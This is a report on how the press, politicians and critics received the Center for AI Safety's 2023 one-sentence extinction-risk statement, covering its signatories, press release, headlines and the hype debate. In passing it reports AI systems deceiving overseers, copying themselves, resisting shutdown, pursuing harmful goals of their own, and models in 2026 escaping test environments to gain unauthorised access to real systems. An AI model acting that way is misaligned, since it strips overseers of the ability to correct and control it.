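# Press reception of the Center for AI Safety's extinction-risk statement, May 30 to June 5, 2023

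## What did the statement say, and how was it put before the press?

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence, signed by more than 350 people. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies and two of the scientists whose research had made those companies possible. The New York Times, the BBC and many other outlets reported the statement that week. Critics responded almost immediately. Some suspected that the warning served the companies' interests, and others that it drew attention away from harm AI was already causing.

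The 22-word sentence does not explain how AI would kill everyone, and it gives no probability, date or policy. Nor does it name anyone who ought to act, as the German broadcaster DW noted the same day in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Someone who expects extinction within ten years could sign it, and so could someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand this century but thinks the stakes justify the effort. They need to agree only that work on this risk should rank alongside work on pandemics and nuclear war.

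Explanations of how AI could cause disaster appeared outside the statement. DW reported that shortly before releasing it, CAIS had published a discussion of four routes to disaster described by Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories. A malicious person could set an AI to do harm. An AI could misinterpret a badly specified goal. It could develop intermediate goals of its own that badly harm people. Further off, something like evolutionary pressure could favour AI systems that look after themselves. Entrepreneur's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* reported another list of dangers, from CAIS director Dan Hendrycks: bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, misinformation on a global scale, and a dependence on AI so deep that people could no longer switch it off. These dangers call for different remedies, so if the statement had included a second sentence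 on mechanism, the signatories would have had to start choosing among them. Controls on who can use a model, for example, may stop a bioweapon but do nothing about a system that pursues goals of its own.

### Why it was so short

The idea of a single sentence came from David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement, and that for most of his time in the field extinction had been "a taboo topic" which researchers thought could damage their careers. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls telling his labmates over drinks, as a master's student in Montreal, that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth". They looked at him as if he were crazy. He also writes that Bengio, who was one of his supervisors and is listed second among the 2023 signatories, later attributed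 such worries to people reading too much science fiction. The argument that followed on the group's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

Less than six weeks before the release, Krueger (2023) asked why more experts did not speak up in *Facing AI extinction*, a New Scientist comment piece. He opened with a recent White House briefing at which press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone on Earth.

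CAIS wrote and hosted the statement. The organisation researches AI safety, tries to bring more people into the field, and lobbies for policy. Hendrycks was 28 and had finished his doctorate only the year before, according to *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile of him. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dan Hendrycks*, his earlier work included benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models; the best known is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects.

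The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) placed a preamble more than twice as long above the single sentence of its *Statement on AI Risk*. CAIS wrote that people were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI" but found it hard to raise the most severe ones, and that the statement was meant to help. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. Suppose that half the researchers in a department privately worry about extinction, but each keeps quiet because they believe the others would laugh. Their silence then confirms that belief. A public list of names breaks this cycle and creates common knowledge in the fairly exact sense of the phrase, because every reader learns who is worried and knows that other readers have learned it too. Hendrycks described the effect more plainly to Roose (2023) in the New York Times report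 on the statement, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers".

CAIS deliberately kept the statement short. Hendrycks told Roose that it had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that "dilutes the message", and that brevity let experts who disagreed about the particular risks or remedies sign together. He gave Fortune a similar reason, saying that in a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He said policies could come later and hoped the statement would prompt people to think about them.

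He had a recent example of the alternative in the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had published in March 2023. The letter asked AI developers to stop training their largest models for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, but few people from the leading AI companies did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the new one-sentence statement had even less nuance. But it didn't ask anyone to pause anything, which he thought was "no doubt a big draw" for the company heads. The two documents came close enough together that the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) presented the second as experts coming together "again".

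The statement's brevity had a drawback, which one signatory described within two days. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had signed because he thought AI deserved the same effort as future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". After seeing the headlines, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the sentence as a comparison between three dangers, and said he should have focused on "extinction" instead. Schneier is a single case, and nobody polled the other signatories, but his post somewhat weakens the argument from common knowledge. The list of names is good evidence that many people accept the statement's 22 words, but poorer evidence of what each of them believes.

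### Who signed and who did not

Roose reported that CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent researchers. It then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed it. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

Five names headed the list:

- Geoffrey Hinton, emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, had left Google that month so that he could, he said, speak more freely about AI's potential harms.
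- Yoshua Bengio, professor at the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks.
- Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
- Sam Altman ran OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was by then the fastest-growing application of all time according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023).
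- Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, a younger rival that former OpenAI staff had founded.

Altman had been in the news all month. He, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. On May 16 he told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked for government intervention. A week before the statement, he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international AI safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, which he said went too far, but then partly withdrew the threat. DW contrasted this episode with his frequent calls for regulation, and the contrast fed the suspicion about the companies' motives.

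Below the first few lines, the list is much more varied. A copy of the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) from May 31 includes well over a hundred academics, many of them from outside computer science. The signatories also include the climate scientist Alan Robock, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the former UN high representative for disarmament Angela Kane, and Stephen Luby, who studies infectious disease at Stanford. Others are philosophers (Daniel Dennett, David Chalmers), law professors (Laurence Tribe, Martha Minow), the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, and the musician Grimes. CAIS wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia. The list kept changing, and in the later version Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu appear near the top, in places that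 other people held on May 31.

A climate scientist's signature probably counts for little on whether AI could kill everyone. But the statement ranks AI beside other dangers, and people who have spent careers on pandemics or disarmament know something about what it means to make such a danger a global priority. McKibben drew on similar experience when he explained his reason to Meyer. He said the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and he hoped it might "address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

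LeCun was the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who had not signed. He led AI research at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and no Meta executive had signed either. Musk was also missing, though he had backed the pause letter. So was Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks*. Marcus had just argued in the Senate for more regulation. People could therefore be missing for several reasons, from not believing in the risk to not having been invited to sign.

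### The press release

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released the statement on the day of a US-EU meeting on trade and technology in Sweden, where politicians and technology executives expected to discuss AI rules. DW described the timing as deliberate. Reporters also received CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which was longer than the 22-word statement.

The CAIS press release was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside reducing other risks, which doesn't imply that the risks are equally large. "On scale with" does compare their size, but it could refer to how likely the two events are or to how many people they would kill, and CAIS offered no estimate of either. The headline also left out pandemics, the less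 dramatic of the statement's two comparisons, and attributed the warning to scientists, though the signatories included chief executives, philosophers and a pop singer. The body of the release went further, describing the coalition as "establishing" extinction from future AI as one of the world's most important problems, although signatures can establish only that many informed people hold a view, not that it is right.

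The opening paragraph named the scientists Hinton and Bengio first, with their Turing Awards, and then Altman and Hassabis. Amodei appeared only in the list of notable signatories further down, which reversed the order and began with the three chief executives. The list then identified signatories by credentials that a reporter on deadline could copy out. It included the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, the two most cited computer scientists, and the researchers behind AlphaGo (the program that beat the world's best Go players) and every version of GPT.

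The nuclear comparison continued below the headline. CAIS quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, on knowing that "the world would not be the same", and Hendrycks called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed. The two quotations don't quite match, because Oppenheimer was recalling the moment after the first test. Hendrycks also drew a more hopeful lesson from this history, that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and could cooperate again.

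As evidence of public opinion, CAIS cited a poll that it said showed 61% of Americans "believe AI threatens humanity's future". Ipsos had surveyed 4,415 adults online for Reuters between May 9 and May 15, and 61% agreed that AI *could* threaten civilisation, while 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Reuters had dropped the "could" from its own headline, and CAIS repeated this shorthand, then used it again in its newsletter a week later. CAIS also presented the figure as a sign of "growing public sentiment", which a single poll cannot show, and left out that crime and the economy ranked higher among Americans' concerns.

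In the fourth paragraph, CAIS wrote that it was "crucial" to address present harms, meaning the damage AI was already doing in 2023. Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks before returning to the threat to human existence. This first-day acknowledgement was brief and did not mention biased decisions, the example critics raised most readily. CAIS added "arbitrary bias" to the list in its newsletter the following week.

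The CAIS press release listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Press releases seldom mention who did not sign, and Meyer wrote that this one did so "pointedly". The New York Times and DW also reported on May 30 that LeCun's name was missing. They might have noticed this without the press release, since the other two winners of his prize were at the top of the page.

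## How did the New York Times and other news outlets report it?

The New York Times published its article before CAIS released the statement. Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a post on a technology news discussion site, copied an early version in which the industry leaders were "planning to warn on Tuesday". In the later version, this became "warned", but the rest of the opening barely changed. The leaders thought the technology they were building "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity", a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars".

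Kevin Roose's New York Times article put the industry first. Its headline ends with the words "Industry Leaders Warn", and it names Altman, Hassabis and Amodei before Hinton and Bengio. Roose described the signatories as more than 350 "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I.", which was too narrow, since philosophers, climate experts and pandemic scientists had signed too. The article did not mention that the environmentalist Bill McKibben, for example, was on the list. The error matters a little because readers who think all the signatories build AI for a living may wonder what they stand to gain.

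The first dangers Roose described were that chatbots could spread propaganda at scale or eliminate millions of white-collar jobs. Neither would directly kill anyone. He then turned to more powerful systems, which "some believe" could cause "societal-scale disruptions within a few years", and added that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". This is a fair comment on the statement, because its 22 words contain no explanation. But CAIS listed scenarios on its website, and other reporters used the list that day. Roose's article gave no account of how AI might cause extinction.

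Roose was sharper on the oddity of company heads arguing that a technology they were "furiously racing to build faster than their competitors" posed grave risks and needed tighter regulation. The article's only explanation is Hendrycks's remark about a "coming-out", which may well be true of several of them. Roose didn't mention the rival explanation, that the warning was good for business, although he reported that Altman wanted makers of the largest models to register for a government licence.

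Roose's article mentions sceptics in its eleventh paragraph but doesn't name them. They think AI is "still too immature" to threaten humanity's existence, and they worry more about biased and incorrect answers. The next paragraph begins with "But" and argues that AI already beats people at some tasks and may soon match them at most. Roose comes closest to naming a dissenter when he notes in brackets that LeCun had not signed.

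### From "mitigating the risk" to "could wipe out humanity"

The next morning, three of the twelve British papers in Guernsey Press' front-page round-up, *What the papers say*, led on the warning. The Times reported that experts feared AI was "as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war or pandemic" unless governments regulated it. The Daily Mail and the i said AI could wipe out humanity. Four others (the Guardian, the Daily Telegraph, the Independent and the Daily Mirror) led on Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages, which ministers were withholding from the Covid-19 inquiry. The remaining five each led on a different story.

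CAIS asked the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and took the existence of that risk for granted. Allen's Daily Mail article, *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’*, presented that assumption as the news and left the request for the third sentence. Her headline follows strictly from the statement, since any risk of extinction from AI, even one in a million, means that AI could wipe out humanity. But few people read a front page that literally. "Wipe out" also presents AI as the killer, while several of the dangers CAIS described involve people using AI against each other.

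The comparison with nuclear war changed more, starting with the Center for AI Safety's own press release, which replaced "alongside" with "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose wrote "on a par with". Zahn's (2023) ABC News article, *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, used "like pandemics and nuclear war" in the headline and "mass extinction" in the first sentence. Allen's second headline was "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'", though nobody quoted in her article used the words in quotation marks. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* went furthest, describing the signatories as thinking AI had "as much of a possibility" of causing extinction as pandemics and nuclear war, though the statement gives no probabilities.

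Some signatories went further than the statement. David Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence format, told Allen that future AI systems "may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons". After hearing that, a reporter might reasonably have thought "as bad as nuclear war" was the more cautious wording.

The US public broadcaster NPR added ideas to the statement rather than strengthening its comparison. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, a local station's copy of the NPR report, opens with experts warning that AI could "soon" be smarter than people and that it is time for limits so that AI doesn't "take control over humans or destroy the world". Many signatories believed all of this, but the statement contains nothing about timing, limits or a takeover.

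### Six reports compared

*Experts*, O'Brien's (2023) article for the Associated Press, included more of the surrounding argument than Roose's article did. So did the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. The table compares these two articles with four other reports. Newspapers across the United States run Associated Press articles, and the headline given here for O'Brien's is the one used by The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State.

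| Report | Headline | Wording of the claim | Critics named | How disaster might happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times | A.I. Poses "Risk of Extinction," Industry Leaders Warn | AI "might one day pose an existential threat" | None | Not explained |
| BBC | Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn | AI "could lead to the extinction of humanity" | Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan, Elizabeth Renieris | Weapons, misinformation, concentrated power, human dependence |
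| O’Brien, Associated Press | Experts: AI raises the risk of extinction | "perils that artificial intelligence poses to humankind" | None, but one sentence on unnamed critics | AI systems that "get out of control" |
| Allen, Daily Mail | A.I. "could wipe out humanity" | A threat "on a par with nuclear war and pandemics" | Mhairi Aitken, Oscar Maldonado | Fake news that starts a war, chemical weapons, AI competing with humanity |
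| Los Angeles Times | Prominent AI leaders warn of "risk of extinction" from new technology | AI's "potential power to harm — or even end — human life" | Alex Kantrowitz, Brian Merchant | Chemical weapons, disinformation, dependence, AI beyond human control |
| Vice | AI CEOs Say AI Poses "Risk of Extinction" … Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This | "as much of a possibility" of extinction as pandemics and nuclear war | Sasha Luccioni, Emily Bender, Deborah Raji | Not explained |

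The reported scenarios explain extinction less well than they seem to. The BBC took four from the CAIS website, and only the first, in which someone uses AI to build weapons, leads at all directly to mass death. In the last, "enfeeblement", people come to depend on machines as they do in the film *Wall-E*, where humanity is helpless but still alive. The BBC left out loss of control, which the Los Angeles Times included, and which is the danger people usually mean when they talk about AI itself causing extinction. O'Brien gave the clearest account. Krueger told him that an AI would not need to be conscious or choose its own goals to be a threat, and that systems getting out of control were historically the most controversial of the dangers. Hendrycks added that "nobody is saying" ChatGPT or GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was the cause for concern. Readers who had tried ChatGPT and found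 it clumsy needed to know that, but neither Roose nor the BBC reported it.

The New York Times and the Associated Press named no critics of the statement, while the Daily Mail, a tabloid, named two, one at the Alan Turing Institute and one at the University of Surrey. O'Brien's AP story did include both of the main complaints in a single sentence: that the warnings hyped the companies' products, and that they distracted from regulation of existing problems. The BBC quoted Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, from an earlier interview, got a fresh comment from Renieris, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and included a reply from Hendrycks. Vice was as one-sided as Roose's Times story, but against the statement. It called the warning "fear-mongering" in its own voice and quoted three critics, but no defender of the statement apart from the preamble on the CAIS website.

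The Los Angeles Times seems to have changed its headline. The article's web address still contains the question "is it a marketing ploy", but the headline does not. News sites usually generate the address from an early headline and keep it when an editor rewrites the headline, so the paper probably dropped the question, though it printed no note about a change. It still reported the suspicion in the article, citing Kantrowitz, a technology writer, and Merchant, its own columnist.

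Other outlets expressed suspicion in their headlines. Vice's headline borrowed a joke from a television sketch in which a man in a hot-dog costume joins the search for whoever crashed a hot-dog-shaped car. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* made much the same joke. Popular Science stated its suspicion directly in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

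### Too little alarm?

Oliver Darcy, who covered the media for CNN, thought the press had been too calm. In *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction*, Darcy (2023) asked on May 31 whether "we" were taking the warning seriously enough. He wrote in his newsletter, CNN's *A.I.'s Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), that news organisations had treated the statement "as just another headline, mixed in with a garden variety of stories", and that some major ones had not put it on their homepages. It reminded him of early 2020, when newsrooms ran stories about a virus spreading abroad but grasped what it meant only after it had "upended the world". He suspected that journalists found it hard to believe in "a Hollywood-style science fiction apocalypse".

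Darcy named no outlets and gave no count, and the British front pages the next morning don't fit his complaint very well. His comparison with the pandemic also assumes what sceptics dispute, because it picks a warning that came true. Reporters in early 2020 could count cases and deaths, but the statement gave them no such figures. His essay quoted no sceptics, though the list of links below it included Arwa Mahdawi of the Guardian, who did not expect AI to end civilisation in the near future. The newsletter then turned to the Hollywood writers' strike and the ratings for the last episode of *Succession*. Still, his point about proportion has some merit, since an editor who believed there was even a small chance of extinction could hardly think one day's story was enough.

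Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), published on June 7, suggested that AI was an existential question for reporters because experts were debating whether it threatened human existence. On this view, an editor can cover the dispute prominently without first deciding who is right. The magazine put the matter to John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock and has a policy of covering existential threats first. Even there, Mecklin said, the article on the statement was "a short piece" that reported its release and noted the differing views. He thought such warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing the technology.

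Three years later the subject drew attention more easily. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the reaction when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The 2023 statement had given no timeframe or probability. Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

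### Downing Street and the White House

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In remarks that the BBC reported at length, he began by telling reporters that AI was helping paralysed people to walk and discovering new antibiotics. He mentioned his meeting with AI company heads the week before and promised to raise the subject again in the United States. Then he said people would be concerned by "reports that AI poses existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted them "to be reassured". CAIS had asked for the risk to be treated as a global priority, but Sunak responded more to the headlines and the public's worry than to that request.

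In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, a New Statesman article of May 31, Hayward (2023) contrasted the warning with the British government's "pro-innovation" policy of light regulation, announced in March. Sunak said nothing that week that departed from that policy.

Near the end of a White House briefing that was mostly about the federal debt ceiling, a reporter asked whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic" (White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Jean-Pierre replied that AI was among the most powerful technologies of the time, that its risks had to be mitigated before anyone could seize its opportunities, and that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. She did not say whether Biden agreed. She also called the statement a letter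 from "Elon Musk and CEOs", but Musk hadn't signed it, so she may have been thinking of the pause letter.

Earlier that spring she had laughed at a similar question. The May 30 transcript marks laughter several times, including during an exchange about Beyoncé, but not during this one. This is a small sign that the subject had become more respectable, or at least that she expected the question.

*AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first* (Stokols and Egan, 2023), a Politico newsletter from the same day, gave the statement two paragraphs and spent far more space on fake images, a more immediate AI problem for the White House press office. A picture that appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon had spread online the week before, and the S&P 500 share index briefly fell 0.3%, a loss of about $500 billion. A White House press aide told one reporter that she was dealing with inquiries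 about such images every day.

Biden spoke about the risks of AI on June 1, in a speech to graduates of the US Air Force Academy. The Washington Examiner quoted him as saying that he had met eight leading AI scientists, some of whom feared that AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". He did not mention extinction in that passage.

### Warnings in the wider news

British newspapers were already running many headlines about the dangers of AI when the statement appeared. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January 1 to May 30, 2023, by theme. "Impending danger" was the largest theme, with 248 headlines, or 37%. Another 26% explained what AI was or reported a new product, and 13% described something good it could do. The monthly total of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

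The period they studied includes the day the statement was released but ends before the front pages of May 31, so almost all of this growth came earlier and the statement cannot have caused it. The danger theme is also much broader than extinction and includes a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Over the five months, the Daily Mail's headlines were less alarming than its May 31 front page might suggest. The danger theme made up 29% of them, against 47% at The Times, although the Daily Mail's share is based on only about 30 headlines.

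Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used a larger sample of 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The sample runs from May 31, 2022 to May 31, 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's release, so it includes the first two days of the statement's coverage. It covers the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail but not the New York Times, because the researchers left out sites that require a subscription.

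They ran every sentence that mentioned AI through software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes. For example, it labels the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" a "Warning", with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. The share of warnings tripled after ChatGPT's release. Their number rose from 37 in the first six months to 845 in the second, partly because there was far more text. The software applies this label almost only to the word "warn" and its relatives, which appear in the headlines of Roose, the BBC, the Los Angeles Times and ABC News. References to people in charge, such as chief executives and politicians, also rose by about 70% as a share of all labels. Roose's phrase "Industry Leaders Warn" fits both trends. But two days of coverage can have added only a little to totals for a whole year.

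Two of the researchers also classified 400 sentences about danger by hand, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud. Very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to around 30% of the sentences, and this category would presumably include a warning of extinction with no mechanism. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can, rose from 15 before the release to 100 after, but stayed at about 1.9% of the total. Most of the new warnings were probably about something more immediate than the AI that worried the signatories.

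## Was the warning hype that served the AI companies?

Critics who called the statement hype said that it exaggerated the danger, advertised the companies' products, or was a bid for rules that would suit those companies. Many made all three accusations. But evidence for one may do little to support the others, since a warning that helps sell products can still be accurate, and people can sincerely believe a warning that turns out to be false.

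### Did it exaggerate the danger?

Yann LeCun of Meta thought the fears were overblown. The BBC quoted his tweet that AI researchers' "most common reaction" to such "prophecies of doom" was "face palming", but reported no figures to support it. The statement's 350 signatories were volunteers, so the list shows that more than a handful of researchers were worried, but not that most were.

Arvind Narayanan's objection was about the technology. Before the statement came out, he had told the BBC that "current AI is nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise". He was surely right about the AI of spring 2023, and few signatories would have disagreed. Hendrycks said nobody was worried about ChatGPT. Narayanan then made a better argument in a joint response with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the data scientist Jeremy Howard, which Schneier quoted with approval. They accepted that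 the danger might be real and disputed only how near it was. They wrote that most signatories probably believed "runaway AI is a way off yet" and would need a major scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, more urgent risks deserved more weight.

Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected angrier replies. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the extinction claim "BS" and the statement "a 'look at me' by software people". She contrasted the claimed risk with the "real, existing risks" of global warming and nuclear weapons. The fact that nuclear warheads already existed in 2023, unlike an AI that could kill everyone, is a good reason to be more confident about the nuclear danger, but it doesn't show that the risk of extinction from AI is zero.

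The complaint that nobody had explained how AI would cause extinction is harder to answer. Most of the scenarios CAIS gave reporters fell well short of extinction. The complaint came up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) objected that he had not answered the most essential question. That same week, Axios described some ways it could happen, including an AI that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down. Even this account ends with people losing control and doesn't explain how they would die.

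People who fear extinction often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes both of the points in dispute, that AI will be far more capable than people and that it will work against them.

The sceptical judgements of AI's capability from 2023 are badly out of date. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, PBS reported. Axios described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. "A way off yet" is much less comforting than it was, but greater capability doesn't settle whether AI would turn against people, or whether people could stop it.

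### Was it marketing?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that the statement looked like "a media stunt". She said it made the companies' technology seem far more powerful than it was and drew attention away from present harms. She also tweeted that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'", everyone should act like the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo and unmask them. In the cartoon, the monster usually turns out to be a man with something to gain from frightening people. Goudarzi (2023) quoted the tweet in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adding that language models "aren't very good at innovating" and that their output often contains errors, though it sometimes sounds authoritative.

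Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns for more ethical AI, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared it to the bluff of someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight. He then sent Popular Science a milder summary: "They mean well. Most of them." Matteo Wong argued against the warning in The Atlantic on June 2.

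In a column from earlier that spring, which Salon quoted, Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times argued that warnings about AI could help OpenAI sell its software. He thought OpenAI was betting on contracts with large companies and had to persuade them to "climb aboard" if they wanted to survive an upheaval led by AI. This makes sense for warnings about jobs and whole industries, since a company might well buy a product that its competitors could use to ruin it. It's less clear why a warning of human extinction would persuade a company to buy. The argument works only if buyers take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" and ignore the rest. Some may have done so, but the critics quoted in that week's coverage offered no direct evidence, such as an internal memo or a customer whom the warning had won over.

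The marketing explanation also fits only some of the signatories. Many were academics with no AI company to promote, and Hinton had given up his job at Google. Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna later accepted that some of the people who sign such statements are genuinely concerned, according to Religion News Service. For others, they write, the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment or money for research centres. That last motive could apply to some academics too. But almost everyone who studies a danger needs funding, including people who study the harms Bender cares about, so the need for funding doesn't distinguish the two camps very well.

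LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it was building AI and benefited if people thought the technology was safe. No Meta executive signed the statement, which would be odd if frightening the public were plainly the best way to sell AI.

By 2026 many of the products that first drew the marketing accusation were gone, but critics were still making it. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), a University of Washington notice from May, drew attention to a BBC article called "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Bender told the BBC that the companies' latest warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The computer scientist Cal Newport called the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he urged the companies to explain what their tools were good for, as ordinary consumer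 businesses do, and to affirm that they had no intention of causing existential damage. That would be less alarming, but a company that believed its product might cause such damage could hardly give the assurance honestly.

### Was it a bid for friendly rules?

Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. In a passage quoted by Salon, she pointed out that the statement didn't call for a pause, which "would risk freezing OpenAI's lead". The pause letter had covered only systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to wait while its rivals caught up. A general call to mitigate risk required nothing of OpenAI. Lomas noted that the company was meanwhile backing efforts to design "democratic processes" for steering AI.

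The statement proposes no rule, so this accusation depends on what the executives were asking for elsewhere. Altman wanted the makers of the largest models to need a government licence. If a licence cost $10 million in tests and legal fees, OpenAI could easily pay, but a start-up with ten employees might have to close. In *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made this argument about the regulations that Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured. Zuckerberg had not signed the statement, so a company could evidently seek rules that suited it without mentioning extinction.

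Schneier and Sanders also noted that big American companies had lobbied to exempt their general-purpose AI from the strictest parts of the European Union's planned law. This lobbying and Altman's threat to leave Europe are fairly good evidence that the companies wanted regulation on their own terms. They don't show that the warning was a pretext, because a government that believed the danger was real might also introduce roughly this kind of licence.

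By 2026 Anthropic was the main target of this suspicion. In August the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Amodei defended his company's approach to regulation and the way it talked about risk in a rare post on X. But Amodei first wanted laws requiring companies to disclose more about their models and safety measures. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this gradual approach "dangerously naive" for someone who expected very powerful AI within a year or two. Disclosure rules are a weak way to keep out competitors, so the capture theory fits Amodei less well than it fits Altman in 2023, though a sceptic could still reasonably ask why he would start with a modest law if the danger was so large.

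### Who paid for CAIS?

Alex Kantrowitz noted on the day of the statement that CAIS's funding was opaque, and he wondered whether the campaign was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times explained that Facebook had once asked for rules and then gained a say when lawmakers wrote them. The newspaper asked CAIS who funded the center and got no immediate answer.

Much of the money behind the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) came through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treated advanced AI as one of its main causes. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* records another $1.43 million in February 2023. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records a further $4.03 million in April,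 the month before the statement, and describes CAIS as working on "research, field-building, and advocacy". The three grants total about $10.6 million. None of the descriptions mentions the statement, but two of the grants were for general support, which CAIS could spend as it chose.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, is a charity and sells no AI. But its founders, who were Open Philanthropy's main funders, had connections with the companies whose heads signed the statement. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021.

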